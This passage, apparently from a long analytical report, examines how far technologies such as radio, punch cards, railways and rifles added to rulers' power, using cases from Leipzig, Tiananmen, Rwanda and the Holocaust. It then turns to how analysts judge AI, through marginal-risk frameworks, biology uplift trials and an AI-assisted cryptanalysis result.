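Protesters can also change what soldiers expect of one another. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Defections by the security forces made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed, but had no measurable effect on violent campaigns.

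The figure of 46 makes more sense as a multiplier of odds than of probability. If defection multiplied the probability of success by 46, campaigns without it could have succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time, because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. Almost every successful campaign would have needed defections. With 46 as a multiplier of odds, defection would move a campaign with a 10 per cent chance of success, or odds of 1 to 9, to odds of 46 to 9, or about 84 per cent.

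Stephan and Chenoweth's explanation is that soldiers find it harder to justify attacking unarmed people, while armed rebels give them reason to fear for their own lives. Their later book, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), adds that more people are able and willing to join a peaceful campaign. In a larger crowd, a policeman is more likely to see somebody he knows.

Critics have since questioned whether the data include enough failures. A peaceful movement that police crush in its first week may never enter the records as a campaign, while an armed revolt of the same size leaves bodies and newspaper reports. Omitting such failures would make peaceful resistance look more effective than it is.

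It is also hard to tell whether defections cause a campaign's success or result from it. If soldiers join whichever side they expect to win, many will desert a ruler who is already certain to fall, and the figure of 46 would exaggerate how much defections contributed to success.

Peaceful campaigns have done worse recently, too. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that only about a third of those since 2010 had succeeded. Regimes can keep their enforcers from defecting by paying off the inner circle and brutalising accused defectors in public, according to Peace Science Digest.

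### If each unit might refuse

A small calculation shows why even rare refusals could worry a ruler. Suppose that a crackdown needs 20 units and that each obeys with probability 0.95, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them obey is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each of five units has a 95% chance of obeying, independently of the others, the chance that all five obey is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. A ruler who needs fewer people runs a smaller risk that someone will refuse, even if those people are no more loyal.

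Few crackdowns need every unit, though. If 18 of the 20 are enough, the chance of success rises to 92 per cent, and if 15 are enough, it is above 99.9 per cent. A ruler can therefore guard against a few refusals by calling out more units than he needs.

The assumption that units decide independently is even less realistic, because soldiers watch one another. Suppose instead that all 20 units would obey on 95 days in 100, and all would refuse on the other five. Each unit still obeys with probability 0.95, but the chance that all of them obey rises from 36 to 95 per cent, which is much better for the ruler. However, the chance that all of them refuse also rises, from about one in 10²⁶ to one in 20, and spare units would not protect the ruler if they refused too.

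A single unit can determine whether an army obeys or collapses. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) proposed a model in which each person acts once enough others have acted. Suppose an army has 20 units. Unit 1 will refuse an order in any case, unit 2 will refuse if it sees one refusal, unit 3 if it sees two, and so on up to unit 20. All 20 refuse. But if unit 2 also waits for two refusals, unit 1 refuses alone and the other 19 obey. A ruler would find it hard to tell beforehand which of these two armies he had.

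### Leipzig, Moscow and Beijing

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. The authorities had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some militiamen had failed to report for duty. Local party officials asked Berlin for a decision, and Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership, promised to call back. No answer came, and the crowd was far larger than the officials had expected, so they told the police to hold back. Krenz telephoned with his approval after the marchers had passed, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

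As far as historians know, nobody in Leipzig gave an order to fire on the march, so nobody refused one. Doubts that the security forces would obey may have helped to prevent the order, but local officials also did not want responsibility for a massacre, and the Soviet Union had made clear that its troops would not help.

The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 shows these doubts more clearly. Eight senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into the capital. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with far fewer armed men. In Singh's account, which Orbach summarises, Yeltsin's side spread false reports that officers and soldiers were leaving the plotters in large numbers. Commanders of the KGB's own assault unit were reluctant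 to storm the building. Although the plotters formally controlled the army and the police, they became almost certain that their troops would not obey and cancelled the attack at the last moment.

China's leaders also faced refusals in 1989 but overcame them. In May, crowds in Beijing blocked the first troops the government sent against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city, and seven retired senior officers signed a letter against using the army. The leadership replaced Xu and later imprisoned him. It brought in units from several parts of the country, perhaps 200,000 soldiers. On the night of 3 June they shot their way to the square, with Xu's old army among them. Estimates of the death toll range from a few hundred to several thousand.

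Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, had advantages that the officials in Leipzig lacked. He had far more troops than he needed, and about two weeks between the army's failed attempt to enter Beijing and its successful one. Xu's refusal did not spread, perhaps because his superiors removed him quickly and other commanders could see that the leadership had made up its mind.

### Enforcers who obey

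The theory that rulers depend on obedience can make refusal seem more likely than it is. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning used court testimony to study Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged Germans whom the Nazi regime sent to occupied Poland. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the village of Józefów. Visibly upset, he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel able to do it, and about a dozen men stepped forward.

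The rest of the battalion killed around 1,500 people that day, although some men slipped away or asked for other duties once the shooting began. Browning estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting. By the end of 1943 the battalion had helped shoot at least 38,000 Jews and had put about 45,000 on trains to Treblinka.

Fear of punishment does not explain this obedience, because Trapp protected the men who declined. Browning attributed much of it to conformity. A man who stepped out left a horrible job to his comrades and risked looking weak to them. Daniel Goldhagen (1996), who studied the same battalion, argued that its members killed because they shared a murderous hatred of Jews. If Browning is right, the attention to comrades that can spread a mutiny can also keep men shooting. On Goldhagen's account, a regime needs to apply little pressure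 when its enforcers already hate the victims.

The dozen men who stepped forward at Józefów did not stop the massacre, because Trapp had enough others. A refusal limits a ruler only if he cannot replace those who refuse or if it changes what other people do. It also matters who the victims are. Leipzig's militiamen might have had to shoot at neighbours and people from their own factories, while the battalion's victims were foreigners whom Nazi propaganda had described as enemies for years.

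## What did earlier technologies add to tyrants' power, and how do historians tell?

Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments, argued at his war crimes trial in Nuremberg that modern technology had already freed dictators from some of their dependence on other people. In his closing statement on 31 August 1946, printed in the official record of the International Military Tribunal (1948), he called Nazi Germany the first dictatorship to use every technical means to dominate its own people. Radio and loudspeakers, he said, had deprived 80 million people of independent thought. The telephone, teletype and radio had carried orders from the top straight to the lowest units, which obeyed without criticism because the orders came from so high up. Earlier dictators had needed assistants at every level "who could think and act independently", he argued, but Hitler could manage with "the uncritical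 recipient of orders".

The telephone helped Hitler during the plot of July 1944. Major Otto Remer's battalion was sealing off Berlin's government quarter on the plotters' orders when Goebbels put him through to Hitler in East Prussia, hundreds of kilometres away. Remer recognised the voice and turned his men against the plot. But the plotters had sent their own orders by teletype, and much of Nazi rule did not depend on orders at all. The historian Ian Kershaw has argued that officials competed to guess what Hitler wanted and did it before anyone told them to. Speer himself admitted that, without the flaws caused by subordinates' lack of criticism, Germany could have had twice as many tanks, aircraft and submarines before 1942.

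Speer also had a motive for blaming technology. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *Speer's Final Statement* remarks that he did not say a word in his own defence. But he had run a war economy that used forced labour, and it suited him to say that technology had turned Germans into receivers of orders.

Political scientists later built technology into the definition of total rule. Friedrich and Brzezinski (1965), in *The Totalitarian Syndrome*, listed six features that occur together in totalitarian dictatorships:

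- an elaborate ideology;
- a single mass party, typically led by one man;
- terror by the party or secret police;
- near-complete control of mass communication, which technology makes possible;
- similar control of the weapons of armed combat;
- central direction of the economy.

In *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship*, Friedrich and Brzezinski (1969) described such a regime as autocracy adapted to twentieth-century industrial society.

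A list of features like Friedrich and Brzezinski's can't show how much the technology added. Britain in the 1930s was a democracy, though it had a single broadcaster, the BBC, and its government controlled nearly all the heavy weapons in the country. The Khmer Rouge decided when Cambodians ate, worked and married, with little equipment beyond rifles. Bäcker and Rak (2021) object that Friedrich and Brzezinski never gave clear criteria for whether a country has one of their six features. Without such criteria, nobody can check whether regimes with better radio networks were more totalitarian.

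### Cheap weapons and costly ones

Two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the novelist George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He therefore classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. Almost any country could make muskets, which he thought had made the American and French revolutions possible. He expected the atom bomb to favor despotism, because only three or four states could afford to build it, and they might agree never to use it on one another while threatening people who could not retaliate.

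Orwell allowed for exceptions to his rule that cheap weapons favor democracy and expensive ones favor despotism, and there are many. Medieval England had longbows but was not a democracy, and the Russian tsars armed their serf armies with muskets. The machetes of the Rwandan genocide were cheap and simple, but they served a government against a minority. Expensive weapons provide exceptions too. Britain had the most battleships in 1900, and its government answered to an elected parliament. The number of democracies rose several-fold between 1945 and 2000, although the dominant weapons of those years were the costliest in history.

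Orwell's rule is more plausible as a claim about who can fight at all. His examples include Boers, Bulgarians and Ethiopians, who could fight for independence because somebody would always sell them rifles. A weapon that only a government can buy leaves rebels worse off.

The number of people needed to operate a weapon matters as well as its price. The battleship was among the most tyrannical weapons of its time by Orwell's rule, but each one carried about a thousand men. In late October 1918, German admirals ordered the fleet to sea for a last battle against the British, and sailors on several battleships refused to go. The mutiny spread to the port of Kiel and then to cities across the country, and it helped to bring down the monarchy on 9 November.

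Speer noticed the importance of crews. In his closing statement, he predicted a rocket that perhaps ten men could operate and that could kill a million people in New York. That would be 100,000 victims per crew member, thousands of times the ratio in the Holocaust. The crew of ten leaves out the thousands of people needed to build and guard the rocket, but they would do their work long before anyone decided to fire it.

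### Railways and the next best means

All these are claims about uplift, and economic historians have tried to put numbers on claims of that kind. The best-known attempt is Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), which asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 if nobody had built railways. Fogel's measure was the "social saving":

social saving = cost of the same work by the next best means − actual cost

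For American freight the next best means were boats and wagons. Fogel began with the wheat, corn, beef and pork that railways carried from the Midwest to the East and South. Water transport charged less per ton, so on freight rates alone the railways had a social saving of minus $38 million. He then added the costs that those rates left out:

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Difference in freight rates | −38 |
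| Cargo lost or damaged on the water | 6 |
| Moving goods between boats | 16 |
| Extra wagon journeys to reach the water | 23 |
| Slow boats and frozen canals, which meant larger stocks | 48 |
| Public spending on waterways that the rates did not cover | 18 |
| Total | 73 |

The total saving was about 0.6 per cent of national income. Including shorter journeys within each region raised the saving for all farm goods to about 1.8 per cent, assuming that a country without railways would have dug more canals and improved its roads. Fogel thought the saving for all freight was below 5 per cent. He concluded that no single innovation was indispensable to American growth, though many of his readers had believed that the railways made it possible.

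The main criticism is that Fogel used the water rates of 1890, when the railways had already taken most of the traffic. If boats had carried all of it, the canals might have clogged and the rates risen. Other critics argued that railways changed where people farmed and built factories, so the "same work" would not have existed without them. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) allowed for some of these effects by estimating how easily each county could trade with every other. They found that removing the railways would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 per cent, an annual loss of about 3.2 per cent of national income. This loss is larger than Fogel's estimate but far smaller than the collapse his opponents had expected.

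Social saving is uplift measured in money, and the choice of baseline is the weak point of both. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argues that most writers never choose one. They conclude that a widely used technology mattered greatly, without asking what people would have used instead. They also favour new inventions over old things still in use. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 is famous for its tanks, but it also brought more than 600,000 horses.

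Edgerton's most striking example is the V-2, a rocket Germany fired at London and Antwerp from September 1944. It was the most advanced weapon of the war in Europe, and Germany spent a vast sum on it. It killed about 5,000 people, and even more died making it, most of them concentration camp prisoners. Conventional bombers could deliver far more explosive for the money, although by then Germany had few left that could reach London.

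Edgerton's question can also be asked of the railways that took Jews to the death camps. The Germans could also kill without trains. In the occupied Soviet Union and eastern Poland, they and their helpers shot between 1.5 and 2 million Jews, mostly close to where the victims lived. Judged by the number of men and bullets needed, shooting was an adequate substitute. But it would have been much harder to shoot 100,000 people on the outskirts of Amsterdam or Paris, where neighbours would have heard, than to send them east by train. Comparing only the financial costs of the two methods would miss this political difficulty.

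### Radio and the Nazi vote

Radio has left better evidence than most technologies because a signal reaches some towns and misses others for reasons that have little to do with politics, so researchers can compare the two groups. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues did this in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), using estimates of signal strength across the country. They used local radio subscription figures to check how strong a signal had to be before more people listened.

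Until January 1933 the Nazis' opponents controlled German radio. Adena and colleagues found that after the government introduced political news favouring its own side, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with radio reception. After Hitler became chancellor, the same transmitters broadcast Nazi propaganda for the five weeks before the election of 5 March, and access to radio helped the Nazis instead.

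The Nazi share of the vote rose from 33 per cent in November 1932 to 44 per cent in March 1933, but radio was only one cause. Stormtroopers were beating up opponents in the streets, and the police had arrested thousands of Communists after the Reichstag fire. The comparison between towns can isolate the part of the rise that depended on radio reception, but it can't measure the combined effect of controlling the radio, the police and the chancellorship.

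Adena and colleagues also studied the effects of Nazi broadcasts after the dictatorship was in place. Where antisemitism had been strong for centuries, the broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews and more hostile letters to *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic newspaper. They had the opposite effect in places where antisemitism had historically been weak. Listeners seem to have judged the propaganda by what they already believed, which does not fit Speer's claim that 80 million people were deprived of independent thought.

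### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Hutu extremists founded the radio station RTLM in 1993, and it broadcast throughout the Rwandan genocide. Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to exterminate them and sometimes read out the names and hiding places of individuals. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, compared radio there to "the voice of God". An international tribunal later convicted the station's founders.

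In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), Yanagizawa-Drott tried to measure how much killing the radio station RTLM caused. Rwanda is so hilly that one village may receive a signal while the next, behind a ridge, does not. He used software to map the station's reception and compared it with how many people local courts prosecuted for violence in each village. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for what he treats as militia violence and about 432,000 for less organised attacks.

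Participation in the Rwandan genocide was 12 to 13 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in the share of a village's area that the radio station RTLM reached (about 23 percentage points). Another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect, so radio reception alone does not explain the result. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 per cent of the national total, to RTLM.

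He estimated that RTLM added some 6,000 militia members in villages where people could hear it and 16,000 more through its influence on neighbouring villages. Together they make up almost 30 per cent of everyone in the militia category. Outside the militias, the share attributed to the broadcasts was only about 7 per cent. The station seems to have mobilised a small number of organised men, who then recruited others in person. Its effect was strongest where few people could read and where Tutsis were a small minority.

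The figure of 51,000 may be too high, because it is based on the number of people local courts prosecuted, which is more than twice Scott Straus's estimate of how many took part. If Straus's estimate is closer to the truth, 10 per cent would be about 20,000 people.

Straus doubts that radio mattered very much. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* reports that about 85 per cent of those who answered a question about radio said it had not led them to take part. When he asked for their most important reason, nobody named radio. Most had joined after an official, a local leader or a group of violent men approached them in person, at home, in a bar or at the market.

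The timing also counts against the idea that broadcasts drove the genocide. Nobody knows exactly how far RTLM's signal reached, so Straus compared four possible maps of it with the dates when killing began in different areas. None fitted well. The most extreme broadcasts that survive mostly date from after mid-May, by which time the killers had murdered most of their victims. The tribunal's judgment listed about ten cases in which an attack followed a broadcast that named a person or a place. Straus points out that even 200 such cases would be a small part of the violence.

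Straus's survey can miss radio's indirect effects. A man recruited by his neighbour would say that radio had nothing to do with it, even if the neighbour had acted because of a broadcast. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks most of radio's effect on militias was indirect in this way. The two also disagree less about the size of the effect than their tone suggests, since 15 per cent of Straus's respondents said that radio had led them to take part, and those respondents were more likely to have led attacks.

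Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that Yanagizawa-Drott knew where people could have heard RTLM, but not whether they listened. The signal covered only a tenth of the area in the median village, and it covered half or more in just 104 of 1,065 villages. Danning also tested the statistical model on villages he had left out of the calculation, and found that adding radio reception did not improve its predictions of violence.

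This is a fair warning, but it doesn't prove that the effect was zero. If other causes explained most of the variation between villages, a variable responsible for a tenth of the violence could easily make no visible difference to the forecasts.

The most recent test, *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (2024), uses new data on RTLM's coverage and on participation in the killing. Killing was more likely to begin immediately in areas that RTLM reached, contrary to what Straus found with rougher maps. But coverage was not significantly linked to the number of people who took part, contrary to Yanagizawa-Drott's finding. The paper proposes that broadcasts helped bring together the first group of killers in each place. Killing may spread the way refusals do in Granovetter's model.

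RTLM probably made the genocide start sooner in some areas, but its effect on the total number of killers remains in doubt. The station relied on the state and its militias. Its promise that killers would go unpunished was credible because Hutu extremists controlled the government and the army.

### Punch cards and the Holocaust

The dispute over IBM's machines is harder to settle because it has no equivalent of Rwanda's hills. A punch card stores facts about a person as holes, and a machine can sort and count thousands of cards an hour. IBM's German subsidiary leased such machines to the Nazi government, which used them for its censuses. The 1939 census asked each person about the religion of all four grandparents. In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black accepted that the Nazis would have murdered Jews without IBM, but argued that the machines helped them find and kill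 so many so quickly.

Black's strongest evidence is a comparison between the Netherlands and France under German occupation. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about a quarter in France. Jacobus Lentz, a Dutch official who worked keenly for the Germans, ran an excellent population register and used punch cards. René Carmille, a secret member of the resistance, ran France's national statistical service. He delayed the work, and his staff never punched the column that would have identified Jews. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in Dachau.

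Historians who reviewed the book, including Henry Turner and Michael Allen, thought Black had greatly overstated the machines' importance. The Germans could identify many of their victims without sorting machines. In Poland, where the largest group of victims lived, they forced Jewish councils to register people and then walled those people into ghettos. In Germany, the Gestapo drew up many deportation lists from the card files that Jewish organisations kept on their members.

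Fogel's method can be applied to the registration of Jews in the Netherlands, which the Germans ordered in early 1941. Officials collected about 160,000 forms. Suppose a clerk can sort 500 forms a day by hand. Sorting them all would take 320 days of work, or four working weeks for 16 clerks, so punch-card machines had only a small advantage over paper for this job. At the same rate, sorting forms for the 80 million people in the German census would take 160,000 days of work, or more than half a year for 1,000 clerks. Punch cards saved far more labour when a government wanted to search a whole population than when its victims had already filled in a form.

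France also shows how much police could do with paper records. In the autumn of 1940, the Paris police registered almost 150,000 Jews in and around the city and built a card index that clerks sorted by hand. The police used it for the mass round-up of July 1942. They set out with about 27,000 names and addresses from the index but arrested only some 13,000 people, because many of the others had heard warnings and gone into hiding.

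Other differences between the two countries can account for much of the gap. Committed Nazis ran the civil administration of the Netherlands, while France had a military occupation in the north and, until November 1942, no German troops in the south. The French government handed over foreign Jews readily but became less willing to deport French citizens as public opinion turned against it. France also had mountains, remote villages and borders with Spain and Switzerland, whereas the Netherlands was small, flat and crowded. Survival rates also varied widely between Dutch municipalities, although all of them belonged to the same national registration system.

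The two countries differed in half a dozen ways, and with only two cases no statistical method can separate the effects of those differences. A good register probably raised the Dutch death toll, but there is little evidence that a machine, rather than a thorough official with paper cards, made much of the difference.

### Steamboats and rifles

Colonial conquest in the nineteenth century is the clearest case of new technology giving rulers a very large advantage. Europeans had traded on the coasts of Africa and Asia for centuries, but in most places they could not hold territory far inland. They controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and about 84 per cent in 1914. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick attributes much of this expansion to a few inventions, including steamboats, quinine against malaria, and fast-firing guns.

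Steamboats let a navy fight inland. The British iron steamer *Nemesis* reached China in late 1840, during the First Opium War. It could enter shallow rivers and tow sailing warships against wind and current. In 1842 a British fleet with several steamers went up the Yangtze to the Grand Canal and cut off the grain supply to Beijing. The Chinese government agreed to Britain's terms within weeks.

Guns changed even faster. A trained soldier with a musket could fire two or three shots a minute and had to stand up to reload. By the 1880s a soldier with a breech-loading rifle, which is loaded at the rear of the barrel, could lie behind cover, fire several times as fast and hit targets several times as far away. The Maxim gun of 1884 fired about 500 rounds a minute. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army under British command killed about 11,000 men in a morning and lost 48.

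Without these technologies, rulers would have had to rely on muskets, and armies with muskets had often lost to African and Asian opponents or died of disease on the way. The technologies therefore added a lot to rulers' power, especially for rulers with no claim to the territory. Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo as his personal property from 1885 to 1908. His steamboats, which porters had carried in pieces around the rapids, supplied posts along thousands of kilometres of river.

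Even these rulers needed other people. About two-thirds of the soldiers on the winning side at Omdurman were Egyptian or Sudanese, and most of Leopold's troops were African. When Indian soldiers in Britain's Bengal army rebelled in 1857, the British nearly lost northern India.

The advantage also shrank as rifles got cheaper and spread. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia bought tens of thousands of them from European dealers and governments, including Italy. When the Italians invaded, he destroyed their army at Adwa in March 1896 with perhaps 100,000 men, most of whom had firearms. This fits Orwell's rule, since the weaker side could buy the weapons it needed. Headrick's *Power over Peoples* (2010) follows the decline into the twentieth century, when guerrillas with simple weapons fought armies that had aircraft and tanks, and sometimes won. Steamboats had never been much use in places without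 rivers, such as the mountains of Afghanistan.

### Why contemporaries expected more

Most of the other technologies had less effect than people at the time believed. Speer and Dallaire both saw radio used to further mass murder and naturally thought it explained what they saw, but neither could see how the same events would have gone without it. The colonial guns are an exception because they were used against opponents who had nothing similar. Germans who heard Hitler on the radio, by contrast, had also heard other politicians, and they had neighbours, churches and opinions of their own.

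The effects depended heavily on who controlled the technology. The same German transmitters carried broadcasts that hurt the Nazis one month and helped them the next. Carmille and Lentz were both experts in registering populations, but used their knowledge for opposite ends.

The small effects found in the radio studies may be underestimates, because researchers compared villages with and without a signal. This comparison detects only effects that differ between the two groups. If RTLM made the men who ran the government in Kigali more determined, the consequences reached every village in Rwanda, including those where hills blocked the signal, and the comparison would miss them.

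## Does AI add destructive power that states lack, and how do security analysts judge it?

Security analysts have to judge AI without the kind of evidence historians have on railways and radio, often in the weeks before a company releases a new model. Many try to estimate marginal risk, which is uplift measured as the danger a model adds.

### Marginal risk

The version that AI companies use comes largely from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper is about open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run it without its maker's knowledge. Critics had warned that terrorists and criminals would misuse these models, but often hadn't considered what the same people could already find on Wikipedia.

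Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps. To illustrate them, suppose a ruler's intelligence agency wants to black out a neighbouring country's capital.

1. Identify the threat, including the attackers and their resources. Here they are professional hackers with a state's money.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists. Hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, long before language models could help them.
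3. List the existing defences. Ukrainian engineers restored the power within hours by operating the switches by hand.
4. Look for evidence that AI adds to the risk, perhaps by letting the agency attack fifty substations at once.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. The neighbour's engineers might use AI to find and repair the same flaws.
6. State the assumptions. The engineers' repairs are reassuring only if they get the software as early as the attackers do.

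When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of AI misuse against these steps, they found gaps in six. They also judged that open models added considerably to the danger of fake sexual images of real people, but little to attackers' ability to find flaws in software.

That reassuring view of software flaws has not lasted. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not change the balance between attackers and defenders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the model as having the strongest overall cyber abilities of any the company had released, and open models now follow closed ones within months. The six steps are still useful, but judgments reached with them need to be dated because they can become outdated as models improve.

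Companies still release models on this basis. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the company's open-weight model "Limited" in four areas, including biological weapons and cyber offence, on the grounds that the model does not materially increase the threat beyond that posed by comparable open-weight models. A trial with two groups of ten people found no material uplift for novices.

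When the baseline moves with each release, small increases in danger can add up to a large one unnoticed. If each new model is 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, the danger after ten new models is 2.6 times what it was at the start. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed date as its baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm will follow, because users can later retrain a model and remove its protections. It also says that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools.

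### Uplift trials

The most direct way to measure what AI adds is an uplift trial. Researchers give one group AI and another only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. Most public trials concern biology, where AI companies fear a model could help someone make a weapon.

Early biosecurity trials found that AI gave people little advantage. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage, which could have been due to chance. RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with AI and those they wrote without it.

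Better models then began to beat experts on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete a set of tasks without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent).

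The trial had only nine successes, too few to detect anything but a very large effect on completion. The AI group got further on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less impressed by it.

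AI helps novices far more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems that took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help, so some participants probably made the results worse.

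These results are compatible because someone can know what to do in a laboratory without being able to do it. Both trials also used models from 2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials since 2023. It lists several with no significant result, but also reports a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, where 1 means no gain.

### States already have experts

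A dictator who wants biological weapons can recruit trained specialists. Ken Alibek, a former manager of the Soviet biological weapons programme, estimated in *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed about 60,000 people at dozens of sites at its height in the 1980s. An AI tool that raised a beginner to the level of a trained technician would have added almost nothing to a programme that already had thousands of technicians.

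Chan and colleagues think even a modest gain from AI could matter more for a state, because a state can combine it with specialists and advanced laboratories. If AI had made every worker in the Soviet programme 10 per cent more productive, that would have been equivalent to adding 6,000 staff.

A ruler might prefer to get the same output from fewer people, since a large staff is hard to keep quiet. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the Soviet programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989.

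AI companies have begun to ask how much their models would help experts, though they publish less about it. Anthropic judged that its smaller Sonnet 5 model gave limited help to people without expertise, but was uncertain how much it might speed up experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the more capable Mythos 5 concluded that the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards.

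For a state, the most relevant question is whether AI can replace the few people who could design a new kind of weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, and none gave it a 4, the score for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic described the model as weak at producing new ideas, poor in strategic judgement and prone to mistakes that only an expert would catch.

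Another of Anthropic's exercises suggests that AI may help a country with ordinary scientists more than one with the best ones. Biologists worked with people skilled in using AI to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had only a general microbiologist. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher overall, but judges could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without it, so the exercise couldn't show how much it helped.

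### Money, organisation and skill

A country that invents a working weapon may gain little from it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that who benefits from a major military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must change to use it. The cost falls if civilian industry also wants the technology. Forces that experiment and define their task broadly adapt more easily than old ones attached to a single way of fighting.

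Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its admirals still treated battleships as the fleet's main striking force while the United States and Japan learned to use carriers in that role. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required less reorganisation, so a government with enough money and scientists could add them to the forces it had.

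In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which improved many weapons but are not weapons themselves. If the military uses of AI resemble its commercial ones, many countries can buy them and an early lead will be brief. Uses with no commercial equivalent should spread more slowly, and a rich state could keep them to itself for longer.

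Stephen Biddle considers skill even more important. In *Military Power* (2004) he argued that since 1917 how armies use their forces has mattered more to the outcome of battles than numbers or technology. Modern firepower kills soldiers who stand in the open, so armies survive by spreading out, hiding and moving in small groups while other units fire at the enemy to limit return fire. This takes training and requires junior officers to make decisions on their own.

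Biddle's best-known example is the Battle of 73 Easting in the Gulf War of 1991, in which American tanks destroyed dozens of Iraqi armoured vehicles with hardly any losses. American crews could see through a sandstorm with thermal sights, but the Iraqis had also made mistakes. They had parked their tanks behind heaps of loose sand, which revealed their positions and could not stop a shell, and had posted too few sentries to give warning. When analysts corrected such mistakes in computer simulations of the battle, American losses rose sharply, even though neither side's weapons had changed.

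Dictators have particular trouble developing the skills Biddle describes, because an officer who can act on his own initiative can also plot against them. Saddam Hussein discouraged both, and new equipment would not have given his officers the skills they lacked. But Biddle's argument may apply less well to advanced AI than to tanks, because an AI system that could plan and coordinate an attack would supply some of those skills itself.

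### Cyber operations and codes

The best evidence that AI adds to what states can do comes from computer security and cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new American digital signature standard. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK had withstood two years of expert review, and finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

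Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts the work by far more than half. Going from 128 bits to 64 would reduce it from 2¹²⁸ steps, which no computer could finish, to 2⁶⁴, which a large group of computers can. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody was using it yet, so the attack exposed no real messages.

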